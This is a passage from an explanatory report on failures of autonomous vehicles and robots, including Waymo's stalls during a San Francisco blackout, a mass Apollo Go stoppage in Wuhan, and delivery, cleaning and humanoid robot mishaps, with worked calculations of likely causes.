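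In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers to some cars. Waymo's account is closest to Smith's explanation about excess requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

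More details came out through the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. A ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) then told parties to support any claim of confidentiality with detailed facts. In a filing on 30 January, Waymo (2026) released the main figures voluntarily. The city answered two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency call records. Together, the two filings give this timeline:

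| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| about 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
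| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later hearing, but that is the number of stops, not cars. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the summary, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

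These figures do not show how badly the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a jam or another stationary vehicle, and that only a manual review could show whether each car needed help. But a two-minute stop also counts the same as a fifty-minute one. At the hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

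The city's records cover far fewer cases but describe them better. SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city considers these figures an undercount because its staff put emergency work before paperwork.

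The two sets of records agree on the evening surge, which supports Waymo's explanation, but they match less well for the afternoon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, yet one was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m. That car may have stopped for another reason, such as the emergency scene itself. Its log could show why it stopped, but the filing does not discuss the case.

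### A queue for help

A short calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. The numbers are invented because Waymo has not published its request rates. Suppose 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. That is plenty in normal conditions if 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, because fewer than seven requests arrive per minute. If a power outage raises this to 60 per minute, the queue grows by 20 requests every minute. The wait for a new request is the length of the queue divided by the 40 answers per minute, so it grows by 30 seconds every minute.

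| Time since the surge began | Requests in the queue | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

After four minutes, a new request has to wait two minutes, the threshold for a reportable stop in California. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, the helpers answer only ten more than arrive each minute, so they need another hour to clear the 600 that are waiting. This may be one reason the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended its service, although the cars still on the road also had to return to a depot or find somewhere to park.

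In a real fleet the queue would eventually level off, because a car waiting for an answer cannot reach another dark junction, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road. Waiting cars can also create new requests by blocking others. Smith noticed some robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis in images of the blackout, and he warned that a poor system for sorting requests could cause "spiraling delays".

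The order in which helpers answer requests therefore matters. If ten cars are queued at a dark junction and all ask for help, only answering the first car helps, because the other nine cannot move until it does. Helpers who pick requests at random need an average of 5.5 answers to reach the front car. If the software recognises the queue as one problem, they need to give only one answer.

Small changes in demand have a large effect near the limit. In the example, cutting requests by a third, from 60 to 40 a minute, stops the queue from growing, and so does hiring ten more helpers. Waymo mainly chose to reduce demand. According to its filing, it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lowers the number of requests. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, went further and said that cars in a regional outage "don't even need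 to reach out" when they come to a dark traffic light (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The company also added an alarm that goes off when requests about broken signals suddenly increase. During the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. An alarm can shorten that delay, but to keep waits short, it would have to go off within the first few minutes, and somebody would then have to decide quickly whether to suspend rides.

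Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause affects many machines that would otherwise fail separately. Staffing plans based on averages fail in such an event, just as a vote among three similar sensors can fail when rain affects them all. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. That may be enough on most days, but the company declined to tell the hearing how many assistants it has for each car in operation, the figure needed to estimate when the next queue would form.

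### The stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Some stood in fast lanes or on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

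Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed the outage on a "system failure" but said they were still investigating. Passengers could open the robotaxis' doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called for help. Local media reported that some were in the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

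"System failure" describes the result more than the cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) reports that about half an hour after one car stopped, a recorded message inside it attributed the stop to a "network issue". It also reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. Zhu's inference is reasonable, but a bad software update or a wrong command from a central server could also stop 100 cars at once.

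The passenger in that car also said that it pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so at least one of the stopped cars could still drive. If the others could too, their fallback manoeuvre was at fault as well as the network, because a car that loses its connection on an elevated road should try to leave the traffic lane before it stops. Zhu made the same point about pulling over.

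More remote assistants could have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had no connection to them. Exact stop times would help to distinguish the causes. If all 100 cars stopped within a few seconds, the likely cause is a shared server or command. A backlog of requests would have stopped them one by one, as each ran into difficulty.

The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported in late April that China had stopped issuing new permits and that Baidu had yet to comment on the cause of the outage. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* added that companies could not expand their fleets or enter new cities, and that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended during the investigation. Both articles relied on a Bloomberg report that cited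 unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The regulators called for an industry-wide safety review, which ended in late June. Permits then gradually resumed in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), again citing unnamed people. In August, OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) linked the outage to a proposed road safety law with specific duties for manufacturers. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so the link needs confirmation from the Chinese authorities. None of these reports contains an official finding more precise than the police's "system failure".

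### The Fourth of July in San Francisco

Many of Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes videos of cars lined up in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some stood idle so long that they had to be towed, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said "several" vehicles were affected. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 affected vehicles in the show's only parking area alone.

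The bridge closure and the large crowds leaving at the same time did cause congestion, but that doesn't explain why the cars stayed still when others could move. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a resident's account of a disabled Waymo with a line of other Waymos waiting behind it. Human drivers slowly realised the line was not moving and overtook it one by one.

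A car is usually right to wait behind a stationary car, which may be queuing for a red light. But if the front car has broken down, a line can form behind it as each car waits for the one ahead. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that he had seen this "chain reaction" block roads. Frances Wang describes a video of a smaller case involving three Waymos on a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped because it detected them.

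Many people in the area lost phone service that night. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once anyway. He was describing what can happen, and nobody has published evidence that the Waymos lost their connection. In a letter to the state's transport secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with traffic and pedestrians before the fireworks began. If that is right, a loss of signal when the crowd left cannot fully explain the cars' trouble.

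The changes made after the blackout may have done little on 4 July, because they covered how cars treat dark traffic lights in a power cut, and the reports from that day describe crowds and jams. Other triggers can still cause the same problem as long as cars stop in the road when they are unsure and wait for help from a limited number of people.

### When a car should ask for help

A car has good reason to request confirmation from a person, who can often tell from a camera image that a police officer is directing traffic or that a lorry driver is waving the car through. A wrong guess at a dark junction could kill someone. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between caution and keeping traffic moving.

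How that choice should come out depends on the wait. Let p be the chance that a helper prevents a serious mistake, C the harm the mistake would do, w the expected wait in minutes and b the harm done by blocking the road for a minute. Asking is worthwhile if

p × C > w × b

Suppose a helper prevents a serious mistake once in 1,000 requests, and the mistake would do as much harm as blocking the road for 10,000 minutes. Asking is then worth a wait of up to ten minutes. The car should ask if an answer takes ten seconds, but do something else if it takes 15 minutes. A rule that the car must always ask doesn't account for the wait getting longer with every other car that asks.

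Instead of driving on, a car can turn off before the junction, pull over or choose another route while it waits. Each option keeps the road clear without the risk of crossing. Smith argues that whether a car clears the road or stops in it matters for how the system is classified. Under the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 system has to deal with its own failures without a human driver. He considers level 3 arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not.

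Relying on helpers also shifts work to people who never agreed to do it. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told the March hearing that city responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted there that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo agreed that it should rely less on emergency crews to clear its vehicles. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, saw the outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

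Waymo's decision to let cars cross without asking a helper when a junction's traffic lights are out removes much of the queue, but it also removes a check. Whether this makes crossing more dangerous depends on how often helpers used to answer "no". The check mostly caused delays if helpers nearly always confirmed the car's plan, but if they stopped even one car in a hundred from driving into cross traffic, the new rule could reduce blockages while causing collisions. Waymo has a record of the answers and could publish how often they were "no" without revealing much about how its software works.

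## News reports and videos of street, cleaning and humanoid robots

Videos of failing robots often reach the public before the company comments, and some failures are never explained. Viewers can then only guess at the estimates and commands that produced the robot's movement.

### Two broken bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies smashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within about two days. Popular Science describes footage of the first, which belonged to Serve Robotics. The robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it veered into the glass. It stood still for a few moments, backed up several feet and later drove away with broken glass on its lid. The second, run by Coco, crashed through a shelter in another neighbourhood.

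Less than two weeks earlier, Coco had announced a new positioning system from Niantic Spatial. The system estimates a robot's location from camera images, and Niantic Spatial trained it partly on pictures from Pokémon Go players. Some social media users suspected that it had caused the crash, which was reasonable because a robot with a wrong position estimate may turn too early. Coco told Popular Science that it was still integrating the system and that the cause had nothing to do with geolocation.

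GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' later explanations. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". A remote operator had decided to steer round one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter, and dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a bus shelter. The clip could not have shown that a person ordered the turn, because a turn ordered by software would have looked the same.

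Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. That explains why the robot didn't stop, but not why it turned towards the shelter. Serve changed its software to slow the robots near bus shelters, which reduces the damage whatever caused the turn.

Clean glass lets light through, so cameras and laser sensors can both miss it. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that winter dirt makes the panes easier to detect, but rain can wash it off. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in his laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor because sound bounces off glass.

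The two Amazon drones that fell four minutes apart in Oregon had the same fault. According to the companies, a person's decision led to one of the Chicago crashes. Nobody has reported such a decision in the other, although the two looked as closely related as the drone crashes. Outsiders have seen neither company's logs. The date of Serve's crash is also uncertain, because GRASP Lab gives 22 March and Popular Science gives 23 March.

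### 868 parking attempts in one night

In November 2026, a video of an empty electric car in an underground garage in Anhui, China, spread widely. NDTV reports that a security guard heard unusual noises at about 3 a.m. and found the car moving back and forth. The owner later said the car's records showed that its automatic parking function had activated 868 times overnight. One viewer suggested that the car was stuck in an "if and else loop".

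A software loop or a person with a phone could have caused the repeated parking. The car's parking system came from Huawei, which was running a contest for owners at the time. Stumpf explains in *An Empty EV Tried To Park Itself 868 Times In One Night* that one category ranked drivers by their use of assisted parking, and the top 100 received points to spend on discounts and in-app purchases. One driver claimed 1,000 parking sessions in a day. Similar videos showed other cars with Huawei's system, and NDTV's *China's Ghost EV' Tries To Park Itself 800 Times Overnight* describes two of them manoeuvring in step, side by side.

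However, the contest counted only parking between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., which weakens the contest theory but does not rule it out. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *無人電動車凌晨反覆泊車 一晚啟動達 868 次 連保安都嚇親* (2026) adds that nothing shows this owner had entered. iDNES.cz's *Auto samo parkovalo 868krát za noc. Byla to závada, nebo závod?* puts the average manoeuvre at half a minute, so all 868 would take 7 hours and 14 minutes. If the car started at midnight, it would have finished at 7:14, with roughly the last 150 attempts falling within the scoring hours. The owner may also have misread the rules, or set a phone to repeat the command and gone to bed.

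It is also unclear whether the attempts failed. iDNES.cz reports that the first 867 were unsuccessful, but unwire.hk notes that no full log is public and that nobody can tell how many ended with the car properly parked. The car could have reached 868 attempts because it was stuck in a loop and kept missing the bay, or because it kept parking successfully, driving out and parking again.

A full log could separate the main explanations:

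| Possible cause | What the log would probably contain |
|---|---|
| The owner used a phone app | A remote command before each activation |
| A program on the phone repeated the command | The same, at nearly constant intervals all night |
| Poor light or faded markings interrupted the manoeuvre | The same interruption code many times, each followed by a restart |
| A software fault triggered the parking function | Activations with no command and no interruption before them |

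Báo Mới's *Lý do xe điện Trung Quốc liên tục tự chạy trong hầm* cites the manual of a related model, the Avatr 06, according to which the system may shift the car into park if an obstacle stays in its path. If the Anhui car had the same rule, a pillar or parked car that kept blocking it should have ended the attempts early. This is weak evidence against an obstacle as the cause, because the manual uses the word "may" and iDNES.cz identifies the car as a different model, the Avatr 12.

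According to am730's *安徽停車場電動車「自我覺醒」 一夜泊車868次驚呆保安(有片)*, neither the carmaker nor the owner has explained what triggered the activations. News sites in at least six countries covered the story, but many relied on CarNewsChina or on one another. None had the log, so the wide coverage adds little confirmation.

Two earlier cases involving cars from Xiaomi, another Chinese manufacturer, had different causes. *샤오미 전기차, 하루만에 70여대 파손”…자동 주차 기능 오류* (이, 2024) reports that about 70 Xiaomi cars were damaged while parking themselves between midday on 14 November 2024 and the early hours of the next day. One driver complained that the car did not stop parking even after it hit something. Xiaomi's customer service examined that car's data and blamed a bug in the company's system. In September 2025, an empty Xiaomi car started to move outside a shop because it was following a parking command from an iPhone,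 according to Pravda.ru's *Автомобиль в Китае сделал 868 попыток парковки за ночь*.

### A delivery robot at a police operation

On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident at a house when a delivery robot drove into the area they had closed off. The robot, DoorDash's Dot, is built to travel on roads and cycle lanes at up to 32 km/h. Officers repeatedly ordered it to turn round, but it was still there when they set off a stun grenade. A DoorDash technician later took it away in a truck.

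Prada (2026) joked in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* that the robot, Dot, was determined to finish its delivery whatever the police wanted. Geo News (2026) also described the robot's behaviour as refusal in *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona*. DoorDash said the robot had behaved correctly: "Dot stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene."

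Both accounts leave out part of what happened. Saying that Dot refused an order assumes that it registered one, and nobody has reported whether it can process a shouted instruction. DoorDash described the stop and the wait in its statement, but did not explain why the robot entered the closed area or why the company could not move it remotely once police wanted it gone. According to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*, a DoorDash spokesperson also told The Independent that the company was still looking into the incident, so it may not have had the answers yet.

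Stopping is a sensible default when people are standing in the road and the way ahead is unclear. It keeps the robot from hitting an officer, but it also leaves an obstacle in the middle of a police operation. To get out of the way, the robot would have needed a second step, such as backing out the way it had come, or a remote operator who could order it to do so. Backing out is also risky, since officers may by then be standing behind the robot.

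La Nación reports that earlier in 2026, two Serve robots drove into a scene where police were detaining a man who seemed to be in a mental health crisis. It also mentions an Uber Eats robot that entered a taped-off crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022 and kept going. The newspaper takes this as proof that the robot's programming did not cover police tape, but a person may have made the decision, as in the Chicago crash, where an operator chose the route through the shelter. A video is not enough to rule that out.

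### The van that dragged a motorcycle

In a clip from Xi'an, China, a driverless delivery van keeps driving along a busy main road with a motorcycle stuck under its front left wheel. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, reports that the motorcycle had been left on the road after an earlier accident and that the wheel had locked completely. It is not clear when this happened. Kundu could not date the circulating videos in *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans causing chaos on Chinese streets*, but an X user had posted about them by 11 January 2026.

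The van's maker, Jiushi, called it the first incident of its kind and promised to improve the software's recognition of "irregularly shaped obstacles", according to Kikar HaShabbat. This is a plausible explanation for the collision, since a motorcycle lying on its side is low and oddly shaped, but it does not explain why the van kept driving. Once the motorcycle was under the van, the forward-facing sensors may have had a clear view of an empty road, in which case only a check on the van's own motion could have revealed the problem.

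Wheel speed is the simplest such check. Engineers express wheel slip as

slip = (v − ω × R) / v

where v is the vehicle's speed, ω the rate at which the wheel turns and R the wheel's radius. A wheel that rolls freely has a slip of about 0, and a locked wheel on a moving vehicle has a slip of 1. At 30 km/h, a wheel with a radius of 30 cm should turn more than four times a second. If three wheels do that and the fourth does not turn at all, something is wrong. A broken speed sensor would produce the same reading, though, so the van needs a second signal before it stops in traffic.

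Motor current can reveal that a vehicle is dragging something, because in most electric vehicles it rises with the force the motor has to produce. A 1,000 kg van on a level road needs about 120 N to overcome the rolling resistance of its tyres. A 120 kg motorcycle scraping along the asphalt adds roughly 470 N, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4. Ignoring air resistance, the motor must therefore produce about five times as much force to hold the same speed, and even more if part of the van's weight rests on the motorcycle.

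A hill with a gradient of just under 5 per cent would add the same load. The software can tell the two apart with a tilt sensor, since a hill tips the van back by nearly 3 degrees and a motorcycle does not. Extra cargo is easier to rule out because another 500 kg of parcels adds only about 60 N on the flat. The software can also check the steering, because an object caught under one corner pulls the van to that side and the wheels have to be held at an angle to keep it going straight.

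These signals also fluctuate in normal driving. A pothole can produce a sharp spike in the current, so the software might wait three seconds before it reacts. At 30 km/h the van covers 25 m in that time, and the object it is dragging could be a person. The safer design slows the van at the first sign, stops it if the signal persists, and keeps it there until somebody has looked underneath. In the Cruise collision, a wheel-slip check ended the dragging only after several seconds.

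Jiushi has not made public which of these signals its van recorded. *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？* (黄, 2026) describes a recommended Chinese standard, in force since 1 July 2026, under which delivery vehicles should store at least the last 90 seconds of data before an accident or failure, including speed, sensor data, remote commands and fault codes, and keep it for a year. Police cannot issue fines under the standard. It also suits crashes better than slow failures. At half a minute per attempt, 90 seconds would have covered three of the 868 parking manoeuvres in Anhui, and a loop that damages nothing might not count as an accident or a failure.

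### A trench across the road

In August 2026, a user in Guangdong, China, posted a video of a delivery van that drove straight into a trench at a roadworks site and tipped over. 快科技's *人工智能“踩大坑”！无人驾驶配送车一路直行* (2026) states that the van had failed to recognise the hole. Kiến Thức's *Xe tự hành Trung Quốc lao xuống hố* reports that the van neither braked nor steered away, but that nobody has established whether the sensors, the software or the map caused the crash. It would help to know whether the trench was newer than the map.

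Kiến Thức also explains that a hole is harder to detect than a wall, and geometry supports this. From a distance, the near edge of a trench hides most of it, and a sensor can detect only the top of the far side. For a sensor 1.5 m above the road and a trench 1 m wide, the visible strip is 1.5/d metres deep when the sensor is d metres from the near edge.

| Distance to the trench | Visible strip of the far side | Angle it takes up in the sensor's view |
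|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7.5 cm | 0.2° |
| 13 m | 11.5 cm | 0.5° |
| 10 m | 15 cm | 0.8° |
| 5 m | 30 cm | 2.7° |

A van at 30 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop. If its lidar sends out beams 0.2° apart, two or three of them reach the trench at that distance and return slightly later than they would from a flat road. Software that discards a few odd readings as noise would miss the trench. A box 1 m high at the same distance would reflect about 20 beams.

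The van's speed and equipment are unknown, so this calculation does not explain the accident, but it makes "failed to recognise the hole" a credible guess. But the van would have driven the same way if it had detected the trench and given it too little weight, as a Waymo car did when it detected flood water and carried on.

ZDNet Korea lists more clips of Chinese delivery vans. One got stuck in wet cement. Another stopped on a road covered with corn kernels and could not get going again. In Shenzhen, a woman tried and failed to keep a van from driving over vegetables she had laid out to dry at the roadside. The vans may have driven onto these surfaces because they were flat or nearly flat, but the article has no explanation from the companies that run the vans.

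### When bystanders help

An uncut video can show more than a short clip because it preserves the order of events. In April 2022, a visitor to the University of California, Los Angeles, filmed a Starship Technologies delivery robot for several minutes and wrote a timed log, which the AI Incident Database's *Anatomy of an AI Incident* (2022) reprints.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:13 | The robot moves to the far right of the path to let people pass |
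| 0:17 | Its right wheels drop off the edge, and it continues |
| 0:29 | It steers left to avoid an obstacle, but the wheels cannot climb back |
| 0:36 | Its right side falls into a planter |
| 1:14 | A skater pulls it out |
| 1:24 | It turns back towards the planter |
| 1:44 | Another skater pushes it clear |
| 2:03 | It moves off again, now without turn signals |
| 2:40 | It goes down a flight of stairs |

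The turn at 1:24 may be the start of a loop. One likely reason is that the skater had moved the robot without changing its map or route. If the planned path still ran along the edge and the map did not include the drop, the robot would be expected to go back. The log is not enough to confirm this, because the robot may also have turned to work out its position.

The log's author inferred that a person took control at about 2:03. Starship's robots may not signal their turns when someone steers them remotely, and movement that the motors did not produce probably triggers a vandalism warning that alerts an operator. If so, the robot took the stairs because the operator could not see them through its low camera. A viewer who saw only the last half minute would naturally have blamed the software. The author considered the whole sequence exceptional. The author relied on the video and Starship's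 public statements and had no access to the company's data.

Shorter footage supports fewer conclusions. Gazeta.ru's *Робот-доставщик впервые в истории скрылся с места ДТП в Москве* (2026) describes a robot that left an apartment building in Moscow, hit a parked car, turned and continued along the pavement. The headline describes this as fleeing the scene of an accident, but the report does not establish that the robot registered the impact, which it would have had to do to flee. No cause has been given, and the robot may have treated the car as another obstacle to drive round.

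Lawsuits may reveal more details. Weiss (2026) reports in *Delivery robot disaster* that a worker at Arizona State University sued in July 2026, alleging that a food delivery robot backed into her on campus and caused "severe and permanent injuries". If the case goes ahead, her lawyers can ask for the robot's logs, which could show whether it had detected her and whether software or a remote operator made it reverse.

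### Cleaning machines

Street sweepers and floor scrubbers seldom make the news for circling, jamming or failing to stop, and operators rarely explain the failures that are reported. Many of these machines work at night in empty shops, stations and car parks, where few people would see a failure. If a scrubber gets stuck behind a row of trolleys at 2 a.m., a cleaner finds it in the morning and pushes it back to its charger. The lack of reports is therefore not evidence that cleaning machines fail less often.

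A scrubber's loop is also hard to recognise from outside, because its job is to drive up and down the same hall. The area of new floor it cleans is a better measure than the distance it travels. A machine with brushes half a metre wide that moves at 1 m/s should clean up to 30 m² of new floor a minute. If that figure falls to nearly zero while the wheels keep turning, the machine is going over floor it has already cleaned. Some repetition is deliberate, for example on a dirty patch, so an alarm based on this measure should wait a few minutes before alerting anyone.

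The best-known complaint about cleaning robots dates from early 2021, when owners of Roomba home vacuum cleaners reported that a software update had left their machines wandering and unable to return to their charging docks. The manufacturer, iRobot, acknowledged problems and promised a corrective update. Because iRobot did so and many owners noticed the change at the same time, the update is a much better supported cause here than software is in the Anhui case. It is less clear which part of the update was at fault.

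Wandering and failed docking may have had the same cause. A robot vacuum typically uses its map to get near the dock, then follows a signal from the dock for the final approach. If its position estimate is wrong, it searches the wrong part of the room and never picks up the signal. Owners could test this by placing the robot a metre in front of the dock. If it docked from there, the final approach worked, and the map or the position estimate was the more likely cause.

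### Robots in hotels and offices

On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot ended up in a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC. The press reports collected in the AI Incident Database contain many jokes about suicide and about a robot tired of its job, but people saw only a 300-pound machine lying in the water at the bottom of a few steps. Knightscope later examined the robot's stored data and attributed the accident to a skid on loose brickwork. This is plausible, because skidding can make a robot's wheel counters inaccurate, but the account comes from the manufacturer and doesn't explain why the robot was close enough to the steps for a skid to matter.

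In June 2024, an administrative robot at the city council in Gumi, South Korea, fell down a staircase, prompting another round of jokes about robot suicide. Witnesses had reportedly seen it circling on the spot beforehand. Officials collected the parts for the manufacturer to examine, but the cause of the fall remains unknown. Turning on the spot is a standard recovery behaviour, in which a robot that has lost its position may rotate to compare its surroundings with its map. If the Gumi robot was doing this, the wrong position estimate that made it circle also later took it to the stairs. An unrelated wheel fault could equally have caused the circling. Neither would explain why the robot failed to detect the drop, which sensors pointed at the floor should normally catch.

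A hotel robot can get stuck in a loop without moving. In 2019, the press reported that a doll-like room assistant at the Henn na Hotel in Japan had mistaken a guest's snoring for a request and repeatedly woken him to ask what he wanted. The device presumably detected a sound that might be speech, found no words in it and asked the guest to repeat the request. After he went back to sleep, his next loud snore would have started the cycle again.

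An error rate that is harmless during the day can be unbearable at night. Someone who snores with every breath, 15 times a minute, snores 5,400 times in six hours. If the device mistakes one snore in 1,000 for speech, it will wake the guest about five times. A retry limit would help if it lasted all night, with the device staying silent after two requests without a recognisable word until somebody pressed a button. A limit that reset after a minute's silence would help little. It is unclear from the reports what limit, if any, the hotel's device had.

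### A humanoid with its feet off the ground

Videos from 2025 show a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about as tall as an adult, hanging from a support and suddenly thrashing its arms and legs while people nearby get out of the way. A balance controller can produce this movement through a well-understood mechanism, though many viewers called it rage.

A standing robot balances by measuring its tilt and moving its joints to push itself upright. The push works because the feet press against the floor, and the controller is tuned for commands that move the whole weight of the body. When the feet are in the air, the same command moves only a leg, which is much lighter and swings much further. The swing jerks the hanging body, the sensors detect a new tilt, and the controller sends another correction.

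Let g be the effect of a correction as a fraction of the tilt that it is meant to remove. After each step,

new tilt = (1 − g) × old tilt

With g = 0.5, each correction removes half the tilt. If losing contact with the floor makes each correction five times as strong, g becomes 2.5, and every correction overshoots by more than the tilt it was meant to remove.

| Correction | Tilt with feet loaded (g = 0.5) | Tilt with feet in the air (g = 2.5) |
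|---|---|---|
| Start | 2° | 2° |
| 1 | 1° | −3° |
| 2 | 0.5° | 4.5° |
| 3 | 0.25° | −6.75° |
| 4 | 0.13° | 10.1° |

A real robot is more complicated, and its swings stop growing when the motors reach their maximum force or the joints reach their limits. By then the limbs are moving as hard as they can. If the controller was trained in simulation only on robots with their feet on the floor, nobody can predict what commands it will send to a robot hanging in a harness.

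This cause has some support but no independent confirmation. Cix Liv, who stages fights between humanoid robots, said after one such episode that his team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. He was there and knew which program was running, so his account is more reliable than a viewer's guess. However, it is a user's account without published records of joint forces and commands, and it may not apply to other clips of the same model.

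Engineers could block the balance program until the feet carry most of the robot's weight, and switch it off as soon as they no longer do. Knowing when to switch it off is harder, because a walking robot lifts one foot at every step and a running one lifts both. Setting a low limit on motor force during tests in a harness is cruder but more dependable.

### Odd incidents and dull stoppages

People are much more likely to film a robot that drives through a bus shelter than one that stands at a kerb for ten minutes. Suppose there are 10,000 failures, of which 100 are odd and 9,900 are plain stoppages. If one in ten odd failures makes the news, but only one in 10,000 stoppages does, the public will read about ten odd failures and perhaps one stoppage. Readers could then conclude that robots mostly fail in bizarre ways, although 99 per cent of these failures were stoppages.

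Fleet size also makes it hard to infer failure rates from clips. *无人配送“即买即用”成真 九识智能率先实现L4无图规模化量产* (2026), a largely promotional article from 紫牛新闻, cites industry association figures that put China's fleet at 47,000 driverless delivery vehicles in early 2026. If each did something worth filming only once in ten years, there would still be about 13 incidents a day. A steady supply of clips could therefore come from vans that rarely fail or from vans that fail often on roads where nobody is filming.

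Companies can also adjust for mileage in ways that favour them. Hansen said the shelter crash was Coco's first collision of its kind in more than a million miles, but one event is a weak basis for a rate. If the true rate were four per million miles, a company would still have one or no such collisions in about 9 per cent of million-mile periods. The count also excludes robots that got stuck, blocked a ramp or needed rescuing, which matter more to a wheelchair user than broken glass does. Chicago's 311 complaints system has had a category for robot problems since December 2025, so residents can report these incidents without a video.

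*Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covers a conference talk by MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve. One of the company's robots in Los Angeles had stopped in front of somebody's pet baby goat and stayed there. She called the robot "thoroughly confused". Its software could identify a pedestrian, but its training had not prepared it for a goat. The article does not mention how long the robot stood there or what got it moving again.

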